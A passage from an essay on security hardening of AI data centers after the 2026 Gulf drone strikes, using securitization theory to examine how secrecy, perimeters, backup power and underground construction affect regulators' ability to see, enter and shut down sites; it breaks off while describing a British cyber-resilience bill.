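# Security hardening of AI data centers and its effect on outside oversight

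## Outside oversight of data centers and the theory of securitization

An AI data center is one or more industrial buildings full of specialized computers that companies use to train and run AI systems. Owners protect these sites with fences, guards, secrecy and backup power because the systems inside are worth stealing and the sites can be attacked, as when drones struck data centers in the Gulf in 2026. Hardening means any measure that makes a facility harder to attack, enter, spy on or disrupt. Outside oversight means the power of someone other than the operator (a regulator, court, legislature, inspector or the public) to see what a facility does, enter it, or have its operations stopped. Some, but not all, hardening measures interfere with outside oversight.

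In an imaginary case, a county air-quality inspector receives a complaint about exhaust from a data center's gas turbines. The address appears in no public register, so she gets it from the neighbor who complained. A guard at the gate tells her that only people on an approved list may enter, and that joining it requires a background check lasting several weeks. She asks the local utility how many hours the turbines have run, but it has no figures because the turbines power the building directly, without a public meter. Each of these arrangements has a plausible security purpose. Withholding the address makes it harder to target the site with a drone, restricting entry makes spying harder, and a site with its own power can survive an attack on the grid. But together they keep the inspector from getting an answer to a lawful question.

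### Why so much depends on a few sites

*Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) divides a data center into computer hardware and supporting infrastructure, which covers power, cooling, network connections, backup and security. The important hardware for AI is the accelerator, a chip specialized for the arithmetic of machine learning. Training a large system takes thousands of accelerators with very fast connections between them. Electricity normally comes from the public grid. If the grid fails, batteries supply power for a few minutes, then diesel generators take over. Backup power and controlled doors were thus standard by 2023, though the backup power was more for reliability than for defense.

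Few data centers are large enough for a major AI training run. Pilz and Heim estimated, with 70% confidence, that the world had between 10,000 and 30,000 data centers, but only 335 to 1,325 with a capacity above 10 megawatts, the size that could then host a cluster for such a run. Between 110 and 225 exceeded 100 megawatts. Probably only a small fraction of the large ones held big AI clusters. These are 2023 figures, and projects have grown since. *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*, in The Regulatory Review, recounts that the county commission of Box Elder, Utah, voted unanimously in spring 2026 to advance a 40,000-acre data center, more than twice the area of Manhattan.

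Cost explains much of the concentration. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, note that the infrastructure is so expensive to build that AI developers often rent it from large cloud companies, though some run their own sites or partner exclusively with one cloud company. This concentration makes the sites attractive targets. A trained AI system consists of numbers called model weights, so anyone who copies the weights has the system. Heim and colleagues also warn that an attack on the computers that serve a widely used model could shut down dozens of critical services.

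The same concentration makes rules easier to enforce. Heim and colleagues want the companies that supply computing power to secure their systems, record who uses how much computing power, verify what customers are doing, and cut off those who break the rules. Providers can do much of this without seeing anything confidential. They already have billing information and basic technical data on how their hardware runs, which are probably enough to distinguish a large training run from other work and measure the computing power it used. They would need direct access to a customer's code and data to verify what data the customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. The paper uses US Executive Order 14110 as its case study. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the paper's technical points do not depend on it.

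Under this proposal, the company that guards the building also reports on what happens in it, which is a problem for outside oversight because some leading AI developers own their data centers or have close ties to the owner. Heim and colleagues recognize the problem and would allow no exemption for a firm's internal use. Outside oversight also requires that someone other than the firm can check its records. Heim and colleagues note that neither the US order nor the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, had developed practical means of doing this, such as randomized spot checks.

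### Seeing, entering and stopping

An overseer first needs to know that a site exists, where it is, who runs it, how much power and water it uses, and roughly what its computers are doing. Undisclosed addresses and confidential utility contracts hide some of these facts. Behind-the-meter power, which a plant on or beside the site generates for the site's own use without going through the public grid, means the overseer can't get a second set of figures from the utility. Operators and governments who withhold such facts sometimes rely on the mosaic argument, which holds that each fact may be kept secret, even if it is harmless alone, because an attacker could combine it with others. This argument has no natural limit, since almost any fact about a building could be useful in some combination.

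An overseer can settle some questions remotely, with usage records of the kind that Heim and colleagues describe. Others require inspecting the equipment in person, such as whether the number of chips in the hall matches what the operator declared. The obstacles are then guards, visitor lists, clearance requirements and, at some sites, the perimeter of a military base. A fence by itself hinders an inspector little, because a guard can open a gate. Access depends far more on who decides which names go on the visitor list and how long the decision takes.

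Stopping a facility requires a court or regulator with the authority to order it and someone able to carry out the order if the facility's operator refuses. With an ordinary customer, the grid operator can do that by cutting the power. Grid operators already do something similar in emergencies, called load shedding, in which they cut power to some customers so that the whole grid does not fail. Cutting grid power would not stop a data center capable of islanding, meaning that it can run on its own power while disconnected from the grid, although a court could still fine the company. If a statute instead exempts the site from a regulator's orders, cutting its power is still physically possible, but nobody has the authority to do it.

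Many hardening measures do not affect these powers. An operator can encrypt the model weights or build a roof that withstands a small drone without limiting an inspector. Some measures that do hinder overseers add little protection. Keeping a campus's address secret, for example, may slow down a lone saboteur but not a state that can photograph the campus by satellite. Assessing any measure therefore requires three separate judgments: whether the threat is real, whether the measure protects against it, and whether the measure hinders oversight.

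In practice, people often confuse whether a threat exists with whether a particular security measure is justified. A legislator who hears that hostile states are targeting data centers may vote for a secrecy rule without asking whether secrecy would hinder those states, or which inspector would lose a source of information. International relations scholars have a theory of how this happens, called securitization theory.

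### The founding texts

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat so grave that it justifies measures outside the normal rules. The term comes from a group of scholars known as the Copenhagen School. In his 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Ole Wæver began by criticizing reformers of the 1980s who wanted to extend "security" from armies to the environment, welfare and migration. They assumed that security is good and that more of it is better. Wæver thought the word carried associations from its long use in national defense, above all the image of a threat and of a state that must respond. He defined a security problem as something that can undercut the political order of a state and thereby "alter the premises for all other questions." A threat to the state's survival as a sovereign unit therefore takes priority over every other matter.

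Wæver took the notion of a speech act from the philosophy of language. A speech act is an utterance that performs an action, such as making a promise, placing a bet or naming a ship. On his account, a representative of the state who says "security" describes a danger, but also moves the matter into a special area and claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it." He wrote that those in power can always try to gain control of an issue in this way, and that nobody can easily prevent them from doing so for selfish ends. He also held that something is, by definition, a security problem when elites declare it to be one. But the speaker raises the stakes by making the appeal, and if it fails, loses authority that a quieter approach would have kept.

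Wæver's main example was Cold War Europe. The communist governments of Eastern Europe treated almost any contact between their citizens and the West as a potential threat, which gave them a pretext for repression. Western politicians who favored détente tried to narrow what those governments could call a security issue. Willy Brandt, the West German chancellor, spoke of stabilizing the status quo in order to overcome it. The idea was that if the regimes faced fewer threats, they would have fewer excuses. In 1989 the appeal to security failed from within, when no one in the ruling circles wanted to be the person who called for order. Wæver's term for moving an issue out of the security frame and back into ordinary politics is desecuritization, and his slogan was "less security, more politics!"

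Brandt's reasoning also applies to buildings. An operator whose drone defenses work has a weaker case for hiding a building's address, so a regulator who wants the address published has an interest in good drone defenses.

Three years later Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the theory its standard vocabulary in *Security* (1998). They kept security tied to survival but, as Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains, let the threat arise in any of five sectors: military, environmental, economic, societal or political. A securitizing actor declares that something threatens the survival of a referent object, the thing to be protected, such as a state, a nation or an economy. The audience is whoever must accept the claim for it to take effect. The book's central question, quoted in Hansen and Nissenbaum's *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (2009),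 is when an argument of this form makes an audience "tolerate violations of rules that would otherwise have to be obeyed".

The book places public issues on a spectrum. At one end, the state does not deal with an issue at all. In the middle, the issue is political, and governments debate it, make decisions about it and spend money on it. At the far end, it is securitized, and officials handle it fast and in ways that may break normal legal and social rules. Hansen and Nissenbaum objected that the first category is nearly empty, since the state regulates almost everything, and redefined it as technical regulation that attracts no political or media attention. The revised spectrum fits data centers well. A project is at the first end when a clerk approves a building permit that nobody has noticed, in the middle when a town council holds a heated hearing about water and noise, and at the far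 end when it skips the hearing on the grounds that delay would endanger the nation.

The 1998 book also corrected Wæver's essay, which had let elites create a security problem by declaring it. Under the book's definition, quoted in the survey article *‘Securitization’ revisited*, an issue is securitized "only if and when the audience accepts it as such." Until then, there is only an attempt, called a securitizing move. The audience can in effect block securitization, so a minister's alarming speech does not by itself show that securitization has occurred without evidence of who accepted the claim.

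### Context, routine and technical authority

Later writers extended the theory beyond the single dramatic speech. Thierry Balzacq, whose work is discussed in *‘Securitization’ revisited* and by Hansen and Nissenbaum, argued that a speaker succeeds by fitting the message to the audience's experience, feelings and interests. His later definition of securitization includes images, analogies, stereotypes and policy tools as well as words. McDonald, in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, similarly objected that the Copenhagen School looks at the speech of dominant actors at the moment they intervene, and so leaves out the conditions that made the speech persuasive. A request to keep a data center's address secret may use the same words in 2024 and in late 2026, but the listeners in 2026 know that drones have hit such buildings.

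In the Paris School, Didier Bigo and others study the everyday work of police officers, border guards and other security professionals, including their use of databases, watch lists and screening procedures. *‘Securitization’ revisited* treats this school as part of the same debate about what makes something a security problem, though not as a branch of securitization theory proper. Its focus on routine is useful for studying data centers because much hardening happens without anyone declaring an emergency or voting. For example, a procurement manager adds a confidentiality clause to a contract, or an insurer asks for stricter visitor checks. A researcher who looks only for declarations will miss the clause that later keeps a water regulator from learning how much water the site uses.

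Claudia Aradau applied the theory to critical infrastructure, the assets that a government has classed as vital to security, the economy or public health. In *Security That Matters* (2010) she argued that the Copenhagen School had neglected physical things. On her account, infrastructure becomes critical through talk and physical arrangements together, not by nature or merely because an official calls it critical. A data center that hospitals, banks and an army all rent is hard to switch off whatever anyone says about it, and each new dependent customer makes later claims that it is vital easier to believe.

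The closest precedent for AI is cybersecurity. Hansen and Nissenbaum found three patterns in how people discuss it as a security issue. In the first, hypersecuritization, speakers link many disasters into one instantaneous chain, in which a damaged network brings down finance, transport and defense together, although no disaster on that scale has yet occurred. In the second, speakers draw on everyday experience, so that a person whose credit card number has been stolen finds it easier to believe that whole banks could be looted. The third, technification, presents an issue as a matter for technical experts and therefore as politically neutral. By this reasoning, the subject is too important for amateurs, and an inspector without a computer science degree is easy to class as one.

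Research on securitization has also noted that a company's fear for its trade secrets and a government's fear of foreign attack support the same measures, and that each fear strengthens the case for acting on the other. An AI developer has ordinary commercial reasons to keep rivals from learning the size of its next cluster. Once officials treat the cluster as a national asset, the developer can also cite security as a reason to withhold that information.

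Hansen and Nissenbaum's test case was Estonia. In April and May 2007, after the government moved a Soviet war memorial out of a park in central Tallinn, attackers flooded Estonian websites with traffic and brought down those of the president, the parliament, news media and the two largest banks. Estonia's defense minister called it a national security situation, and the *New York Times* called it the first real war in cyberspace. No one could trace the attack to an official Russian source, the attackers had not touched electricity or other critical systems, and NATO declined to treat the episode as a military attack that would trigger its mutual-defense clause. It did send experts, adopt a policy on cyber defense and back a new research center in Tallinn. Hansen and Nissenbaum count this as a partial success. The case shows why one needs to ask about each audience separately, since newspapers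 accepted the word "war" within weeks but NATO, which had the power to act on it, did not.

### Objections and replies

Securitization theory offers no way to tell whether a threat is real. Realists in international relations hold that some things are objectively dangerous and that states respond to them. For securitization scholars, an issue's security status comes from the exchange between speaker and audience. An earlier definition of hypersecuritization included the tendency to exaggerate threats, but Hansen and Nissenbaum removed the reference to exaggeration because calling one threat exaggerated implies that others are real. An analyst who follows that rule cannot distinguish between a government that hides a site because of a proven attacker and one that hides it when there is no attacker.

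The 1995 essay suggests a reply, that the theory was built to answer a different question. Wæver wanted to know what sets security apart from other ways of dealing with an issue, and he complained that critics argue over who threatens whom but never ask whether the issue should be treated as a security matter. He allowed that environmental dangers may be serious even if "security" is a poor way to address them. The reply is sound, but it means that showing officials securitized data centers does not show whether data centers are in danger. Evidence about drones, burglars and hackers has to come from engineers, investigators and intelligence services.

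The more practical problem with "audience" is how vague the concept is. In the 1998 book, the claim need only resonate enough to make emergency measures possible. *‘Securitization’ revisited* cites several scholars who call the concept radically underdeveloped, and Wæver has conceded that it needs a better definition. The theory also describes securitization both as something a speaker does by speaking and as something the speaker and audience negotiate, and these two accounts are in tension. Stritzel (2007) is among the critics who have pointed out such tensions in the Copenhagen School's framework.

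Attempts to repair the theory's account of the audience have been fairly successful. Mark Salter divided the audience into settings, such as popular, elite, technocratic and scientific, each with its own expectations. Others look for the enabling audience, whose consent empowers somebody to act. Paul Roe separated moral support from formal support, and used Britain's decision to invade Iraq in 2003 to show that a leader can have one without the other. Tony Blair failed to win over the public but won the parliamentary vote he needed. A study of trafficking in Central Asia took a change of policy as the sign that an audience had accepted a security claim, although *‘Securitization’ revisited* observes that policies change by degrees, which makes them an uncertain measure. For a data center, the enabling audience is usually easy to identify because it is whoever could have refused the exemption.

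Calling an issue "securitized" can sound like a polite way of calling it overblown, and the founders' stated preference for desecuritization encourages that suspicion. Their 1998 book, for example, mentioned the Pentagon's warnings about hackers and critical infrastructure as an attempted securitization, but set them aside because they had "no cascading effects on other security issues." This was a judgment about political effects, not about danger, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that the warnings were hype. Eleven years later, Hansen and Nissenbaum could list a presidential commission, a national strategy and a NATO-backed center to show that the judgment no longer held.

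Defenders can point out that the book calls desecuritization the best option in the long run, which leaves room for emergencies in the short run. Buzan saw the appeal of treating environmental problems as security issues, because the security label signals danger, sets priorities and mobilizes people. Hansen and Nissenbaum add that an open appeal to security draws public attention to what officials do in its name, which gives critics much more to contest than a measure passed as a technical detail. They warn against mistaking technification for desecuritization, since both stop an issue from being treated as an emergency but only desecuritization returns it to public debate. Critics can contest a legislature's open vote to close data center records, for example, but a confidentiality clause in a supply contract may never come before anyone outside the two companies.

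### Applications to AI

Recent studies carry the theory over to AI, though mostly to AI policy in general and not to buildings. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, asked why the European Union, the United States and China all speak of AI safety and yet regulate so differently. They collected official policy texts from 2023 to 2025 and drew a network for each jurisdiction, in which the nodes are terms and a link joins two terms that tend to appear within 15 words of each other. To measure the strength of a link between terms $x$ and $y$ they used normalized pointwise mutual information:

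$$\mathrm{NPMI}(x,y)=\frac{\ln\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}}{-\ln p(x,y)}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability that a stretch of text contains the term $x$, and $p(x,y)$ is the probability that it contains both $x$ and $y$. The value is 1 if the two terms always occur together, 0 if they are independent and negative if they occur together less often than they would by chance. Guo and Zhang then computed how many other terms each term connects to (degree centrality) and how well connected those other terms are (eigenvector centrality). They read high eigenvector centrality as a sign of where a system exercises its power in practice.

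| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term with the most connections | high risk (0.367) | risk (0.388) | *anquan*, safety or security (0.286) |
| Highest eigenvector centrality | conformity assessment (0.455) | education (0.437) | generated content (0.484) |
| Closest neighbor of "safety" | health (0.517) | robustness (0.383) | stability (0.242) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary for different things. The EU certifies a product, the US manages the risks of a system sector by sector, and China governs part of its social infrastructure. The most telling EU term for outside oversight is "notified body" (0.451), which ranks just below the top of the EU list and means an independent organization that checks products before they go on sale. The EU texts thus closely associate safety with outside checking. In the Chinese texts,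 the word *anquan* covers both safety and national security, so an official who asks for it may be asking for inspection or for secrecy.

The evidence is weaker than the precise scores make it seem. The method keeps certain links of protected words such as "AI" and "safety" that its statistical filter would otherwise drop, which may inflate those words' scores. Some predictions were only partly borne out. Guo and Zhang expected "fundamental rights" among the close neighbors of "safety" in the EU texts and "harm" and "bias" in the American ones, but none of the three is in the top five. Most importantly, a network of words cannot show that anyone suspended a rule. Guo and Zhang assume that all three powers have securitized AI and study what happened next.

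*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) is a conceptual paper about where people will accept the framing of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level ability) as a security threat. It predicts resistance from people who know the technology from their own work, because their experience contradicts the abstract threat, and little resistance from people without that experience. It also predicts that audiences will be more receptive when states are strategic rivals, or when there is real progress toward systems with a decisive military use. The argument is especially relevant to closed sites because a state that moves advanced development into classified programs removes the people who could have disagreed from experience, which creates the conditions for its own security claims to succeed. The paper does not test this prediction, but the mechanism is plausible, and it is a reason to want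 some outsiders inside data centers even when the threat is real.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines how politicians and companies use security claims to oppose regulation. It cites Vice President Vance's speech at the 2025 Paris AI summit, in which he warned about foreign adversaries who would turn AI into a weapon. It also cites company submissions to the US government, including Amazon's, which held that open markets and technological dynamism serve national security best. The paper argues that when policymakers equate national security with leadership in AI, they create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation." In Wæver's essay the state invokes security to claim more power for itself, whereas here a foreign threat becomes a reason for the state to use less power over companies at home. Speeches and submissions are evidence of securitizing moves, but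 whether those moves worked depends on which rules legislators then dropped or never passed.

### Questions for a case

*Securitisation Theory*, a short introduction from E-International Relations, reduces the theory to security for whom, from what, and by whom. For a hardened data center, it is more useful to ask who claims there is a threat, who accepts that claim, which normal rule is set aside, and for how long.

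The theory can be tested on Box Elder, where county officials made the security claim when they justified the 40,000-acre project by its benefits to the economy and national security. The commission accepted the claim in a formal vote, over residents' protests, which in Roe's terms is formal support without the moral support of everyone nearby. The third question is whether the commission set a rule aside, and nothing in The Regulatory Review's account suggests that it did, since voting on a construction project is normal procedure for a county commission. By the standard of the 1998 book, this is ordinary politics with a security argument in it. West Virginia is different because lawmakers there took away the power of counties and towns to limit data centers, citing competition with China and the threat of cyberattacks.

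How long an exception lasts is often the hardest thing to find out. New York's governor temporarily halted new data centers in 2026 on environmental and economic grounds, without appealing to national survival. Security exceptions need not have an end date. If an operator wins the right to keep an address secret because of drones, the address stays secret even after the drones stop being a danger, until someone with the standing to reopen the matter does so.

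## The 2026 drone strikes on Gulf data centers

On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another drone came down near a third AWS site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Nobody had used military force against a public cloud before, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from a British defense think tank. RUSI thinks Iran very likely hit the Emirati sites on purpose, since the drones were accurate and the buildings are large. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis, leaves open whether the drone in Bahrain was a near miss.

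AWS's first notice, quoted by 404 Media, mentioned only "objects that struck the data center, creating sparks and fire." According to The Stack, the company took nearly 36 hours to say that the objects were drones. In the meantime, the fire department cut power to the burning site, including its generators, and AWS had to wait for permission to restore it. An outside authority could therefore still shut down a data center during a war and decide when it restarted.

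The strikes damaged the buildings and cut off their power, and water from firefighting did further harm, according to Amazon's account, reproduced in CRN's *Drone Strikes Hit AWS Data Centers 'Due To' Middle East Conflict*. TechTarget's *Middle East AWS attack highlights data center vulnerabilities* reports that nearly 60 AWS services failed. These included basic computing, file storage and database services, so people across the region lost banking, payment and delivery apps. The sites were general-purpose cloud data centers, not AI training campuses, but an AI campus depends on the same kinds of cooling and power equipment.

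Cloud companies plan for the loss of a building. AWS divides each of its regions into at least three "availability zones," which are some distance apart but within 60 miles of each other (Chan 2026, *Iran's revenge*). If one zone fails, the others should take over. But the drones put two of the three Emirati zones out of action at once, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, and customers whose only backup was in a neighboring zone could lose both copies. The arrangement is suited to accidents, which mostly happen in one place at a time, and less suited to attacks on several targets.

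On March 3, AWS urged customers to move their work out of the Middle East and restore it from backups in other regions. It waived their March charges, at an estimated cost of $150 million, and said on April 30 that repairs would take several months, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Stuck With Months of Repairs After Drone Strikes On Data Centers*. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes the company's September 15 notice that it could not restore anything held only in one of the Emirati zones or only within the Bahrain region. Most customers had resumed work elsewhere by then. AWS said it was replacing the equipment and would report on its progress "in the coming months," but gave no date for reopening.

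### What Iran said and what it probably knew

Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran attacked the Bahrain site to find out what part such centers played in "supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities," according to *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026). TechTarget also cites a press report that Iran pointed to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Amazon and Google supply cloud services to the Israeli government and military.

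The US military runs some of its work on AWS, but there is no good evidence that it did so in these data centers. *Clouds of war*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), found no public information either way. US rules require cloud companies to keep military data in the United States or on American bases unless they get special permission, and Just Security's researchers knew of no such permission, according to Cobb County Courier's *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers*. RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew what the sites hosted. It suggests that Iran also wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf, use up its neighbors' air defenses and disrupt daily life. Those motives would apply to almost any large American data center in the region, whatever it hosted.

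Under the law of war, a military may attack a site that serves both soldiers and civilians if the site meets the legal test for a military target and the military benefit outweighs the civilian harm. RUSI points out that an attacker can hardly apply that rule to a commercial cloud, because cloud companies don't disclose who their customers are or where each customer's work runs, and the work can move between sites. This confidentiality did not protect the Gulf sites, and it leaves the operator of a purely civilian data center with no easy way to show that the site is civilian.

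### Later attacks and unconfirmed claims

Data centers soon became an openly declared target. On March 11, the Iranian news agency Tasnim listed dozens of facilities in the region, including some owned by Microsoft and Google, as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure," The Intercept (2026) reported. US and Israeli forces also reportedly bombed at least two data centers on March 5, according to Lawfare.

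On March 31 Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened 18 companies, most of them American technology firms. They then claimed strikes on an Oracle data center in Dubai and an Amazon one in Bahrain. IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* could not verify either claim. The Bahrain claim has some support. Gizmodo reported that the country's interior ministry announced on April 1 that crews were putting out a fire at a company's facility. Amazon was not on the initial list of threatened companies, so firms could not assume they were safe because they had been left off it.

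A ceasefire began on June 17 and collapsed in July. The Guards then claimed to have destroyed Amazon's Bahrain site with cruise missiles in retaliation for an American strike on an unfinished Iranian nuclear plant, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*. The claim came from a Fars post on Telegram, and it-daily's *Iran Reports “Destruction” of AWS Data Center in Bahrain* found no confirmation from Amazon, Bahrain or the Western press. Amazon had already moved its customers away, so the attack, if it happened, would have affected them little.

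Amazon's own statements show that the damage in Bahrain grew. TeleGeography counted one impaired zone there after the first strikes. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) summarizes AWS's September notice as describing damage across several zones, beyond what the system could withstand. Something hit Bahrain after March 1, but this doesn't establish which of the claimed strikes were real.

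### Evidence of threats outside the Gulf

There is much less evidence from other places. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reports a shooting at the house of an Indianapolis official who had supported a data center project there. It treats the shooting as a sign of tension over AI construction but names no suspect or motive. The attack is evidence of danger to people who make decisions about data centers, and physical security at the data centers would not have protected the official at home.

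*Securing the Stack* (2026), a report by the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, says that protesters and anti-AI groups have launched homemade explosives at generators and other equipment outside data centers. This would be direct evidence of attacks on the sites, but the report doesn't say how many there were, where they happened or what damage they did. It cites a magazine article about police warnings of "anti-tech extremism." The report also says that foreign states have gained physical access to data centers. It takes this claim from a business article about the money to be made from guarding data centers, which in turn got it from security firms. Such espionage is plausible, but these firms sell protection against it.

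The best-documented threat in the report is to the utilities that data centers rely on. US officials found that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had broken into energy, water and communications networks, apparently to prepare for sabotage in a conflict over Taiwan. The group spent ten months inside the systems of a small-town electricity and water utility in Massachusetts. It had not yet disrupted any of these services.

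Surveys and sales figures measure worry about attacks. In a trade association's survey, 61% of professionals named physical security as a leading threat to US data centers, up from 40% in 2024, but the Gulf strikes and the publicity about AI could have raised that number without any new attacks in the United States. An executive at Salute, which sells guards and security equipment to data centers, told Bloomberg Government that he had seen "an incredible uptick" in inquiries, but he is in a better position to judge demand for his product than the number of attacks.

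Nobody has a reliable count of physical intrusions at US data centers because, as the American Security Project notes, US law doesn't generally require operators to report them. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in April 2026 asked for more federal attention to the risk. Requiring operators to report incidents would give outsiders more information and help defenders see which threats are real. On present evidence, operators in the Gulf have good reason to prepare for drones and missiles, but an operator in Ohio has more reason to vet staff and protect generators.

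### Defenses against bombs, drones and missiles

The most detailed plans are for a campus in Abu Dhabi that the UAE is building with American companies. The campus is planned to reach 5 gigawatts, including 1 gigawatt from its first phase, Stargate UAE. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story based on six unnamed sources, describes a redesign with several sites, air defenses, stronger concrete and underground halls. Construction of the first phase continues with some changes to protect it from air attack, but most of the redesign is still only planned. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said only that work was going as planned and that it kept the specifics under review.

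Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan controls G42 and is also the UAE's national security adviser. In securitization theory's terms, he can both declare the threat and accept that claim on the state's behalf. It is hard to say who would oversee this campus from outside, whether or not it has blast walls.

Spreading work over several sites protects a service against the loss of one site, but it doesn't protect the building itself or the secrecy of the data. In *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026), a computer scientist says that copying data to a distant region is the cheapest protection available, although it costs more than keeping the copy nearby. Many AWS customers already had such copies and used them to recover. Duplicating a large AI system is far more expensive because a fully fault-tolerant design needs a second set of everything, including the AI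 chips. The American Security Project notes that demand for AI computing already exceeds supply. The Emirati plan would divide one 10-square-mile campus into a network of sites across the country.

Moving live work between data centers can weaken oversight, though keeping a second copy of a bank's records does not. If a regulator orders one data center to close and the service restarts in another country, the service keeps running despite the order. Regulators also have a harder time seeing what the service does. RUSI warns that most governments don't know which critical services depend on which cloud sites, or where those sites are. Regulators could recover much of this oversight, without making the service less safe, by requiring operators to tell them where a service runs and where it would move in an emergency.

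Blast walls and similar barriers do not interfere with outside oversight. Data centers already use blast-proof windows, vehicle barriers and doors that resist forced entry, mainly against car bombs and smuggled explosives, and the UAE is likely to add blast-resistant concrete. These measures can limit the damage from a small drone or a nearby explosion, but they will not stop a heavy bomb. They also protect only what is behind them. Kahn points out that cooling units, generators and gas turbines often stand in the open, and an attacker who destroys enough of the cooling can shut down a server hall without touching it. Walls around this equipment, or spare cooling units, would be worth having, and an inspector could still see, enter and close the site. Extra backup power, which the Emirati planners are also considering, does affect oversight because it lets a site keep running after someone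 cuts off its grid power.

Few published prices exist for these measures. The American Security Project estimates that cyber and physical defenses will need an additional $2 billion in spending by 2030. That figure is rough at best, because it comes from a real estate firm's guide to data center costs.

Air defense would address the kind of attack that happened. Three of Reuters's sources said planners were adding drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming to the Emirati redesign. Elsewhere, air defense for data centers is mostly a proposal. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suggested that data centers in the Middle East might need missile defense, and the analyst Jesse Marks argues in Jones's article for extending the air defenses that already protect oil refineries to cover them. Those defenses are scarce in wartime, and exhausting them may have been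 one of Iran's aims.

Any loss of oversight would come from the restrictions around an interceptor battery, since the battery itself doesn't prevent an inspector from reading a meter or walking through a server hall. Jammers and closed airspace would also block camera drones flown by journalists or environmental inspectors, and a military unit on the site could bring military rules about who may visit. A government can avoid most of these problems by putting the battery outside the fence and leaving the civilian regulator's access unchanged.

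Building underground protects better against air attack than walls do, but costs much more. Larry Hall, who runs a bunker company in Kansas and so has no obvious reason to exaggerate the cost, told Jones that a new underground data center in the United States costs more than $2,000 per square foot, twice as much as one above ground. A concrete shelter the size of a city block might cost $200 million before power, cooling and servers. Construction takes more than three years, compared with one and a half to three for an ordinary site. Cooling, repairs and expansion are also harder, and the equipment that releases heat may have to stay on the surface, where it is vulnerable.

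Some underground data centers already exist in disused mines, caves and Cold War bunkers in the United States, China and Europe, but few companies are building new ones. Officials in the UAE are considering underground halls, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. Of the structural defenses, building underground hinders oversight the most. Outsiders can estimate how large a site is and whether it is growing from satellite images of roofs, cooling units and new construction, but these images show much less about a hall inside a mountain. An inspector can still go in, but through fewer entrances, and she may need the operator's plans to know whether she has seen every room. An overseer's power to order a shutdown is unchanged, but she can use it only on facilities and equipment she knows about.

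### Guarded perimeters and concealed locations

Guards, fences and cameras were standard long before the strikes. Operators have since shown interest in biometric checkpoints, and some sites use robot dogs or patrol drones. Some former officials and people in the industry want security closer to that of nuclear plants. These measures help against burglars, saboteurs on foot and truck bombs, but they cannot stop a missile. They also do little about insiders, who are allowed on site, unless the operator vets its staff. The American Security Project notes that no general federal rule requires background checks for people with access to AI data centers.

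A perimeter affects entry but leaves the other two powers mostly intact. A biometric gate admits only people whose fingerprints or faces are already in the system, so an inspector must be enrolled beforehand to make an unannounced visit. Regulators can arrange this with a standing list of inspectors whom the guards must admit at any hour. The list should also include firefighters, who cannot wait for a background check.

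Secrecy about data centers places little burden on operators but greatly hinders outside oversight. Amazon doesn't usually disclose how many data centers it has, and the exact location of Stargate UAE was not public knowledge when the war began. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map that purported to show the site, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that it is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Secrecy had failed against the attacker most likely to use a missile. It is also of limited value against a lone saboteur, because data centers are massive and hard to hide, as Chan notes, and people who live near such a large building site will know where it is.

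## Critical-infrastructure status in Britain and the United States

On April 29, 2026, about eight weeks after the first drone strikes in the Gulf, a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives discussed whether data centers should become a critical infrastructure sector of their own. Britain had already given them critical infrastructure status in September 2024. In both countries, the status alone gives nobody the right to enter a building or read a company's records. Those rights have to come from other laws, and Britain is close to passing one for data centers. In the United States, the federal status mostly brings voluntary cooperation and legal protection for the secrets companies share.

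### The British designation of 2024

The designation gave data centers the same status as water, energy and emergency services, according to the UK government's *Data centres*, a factsheet on the planned law. Ministers set up a team of officials to watch for threats to the sector and promised operators more help from the security agencies in a crisis, but operators took on no new duties. In March 2026, eighteen months later, data centers still faced no minimum requirements for cybersecurity or for keeping their services running, according to the factsheet.

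The government's main example of the danger is the July 2022 heatwave, when two data centers serving a National Health Service hospital trust failed. The failure took down most of the clinical computer systems at three hospitals and cost the trust £1.4 million in unplanned technology spending. Ten operators earn 80% of the sector's revenue and control two-thirds of its working capacity, so a single company's failure can affect many customers. An inspector who checks cooling and backup systems could help prevent this kind of failure, but hiding a building's address would not.

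### What the new British law would cover

The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill would add legal duties to data centers' critical-infrastructure status in Britain. It would extend 2018 regulations that already cover essential services such as energy and drinking water. The rules would apply to data centers with a rated IT load (the power supplied to installed computing equipment in normal operation) of at least 1 megawatt. The threshold would be 10 megawatts for an enterprise data center, which serves only the company that owns it.

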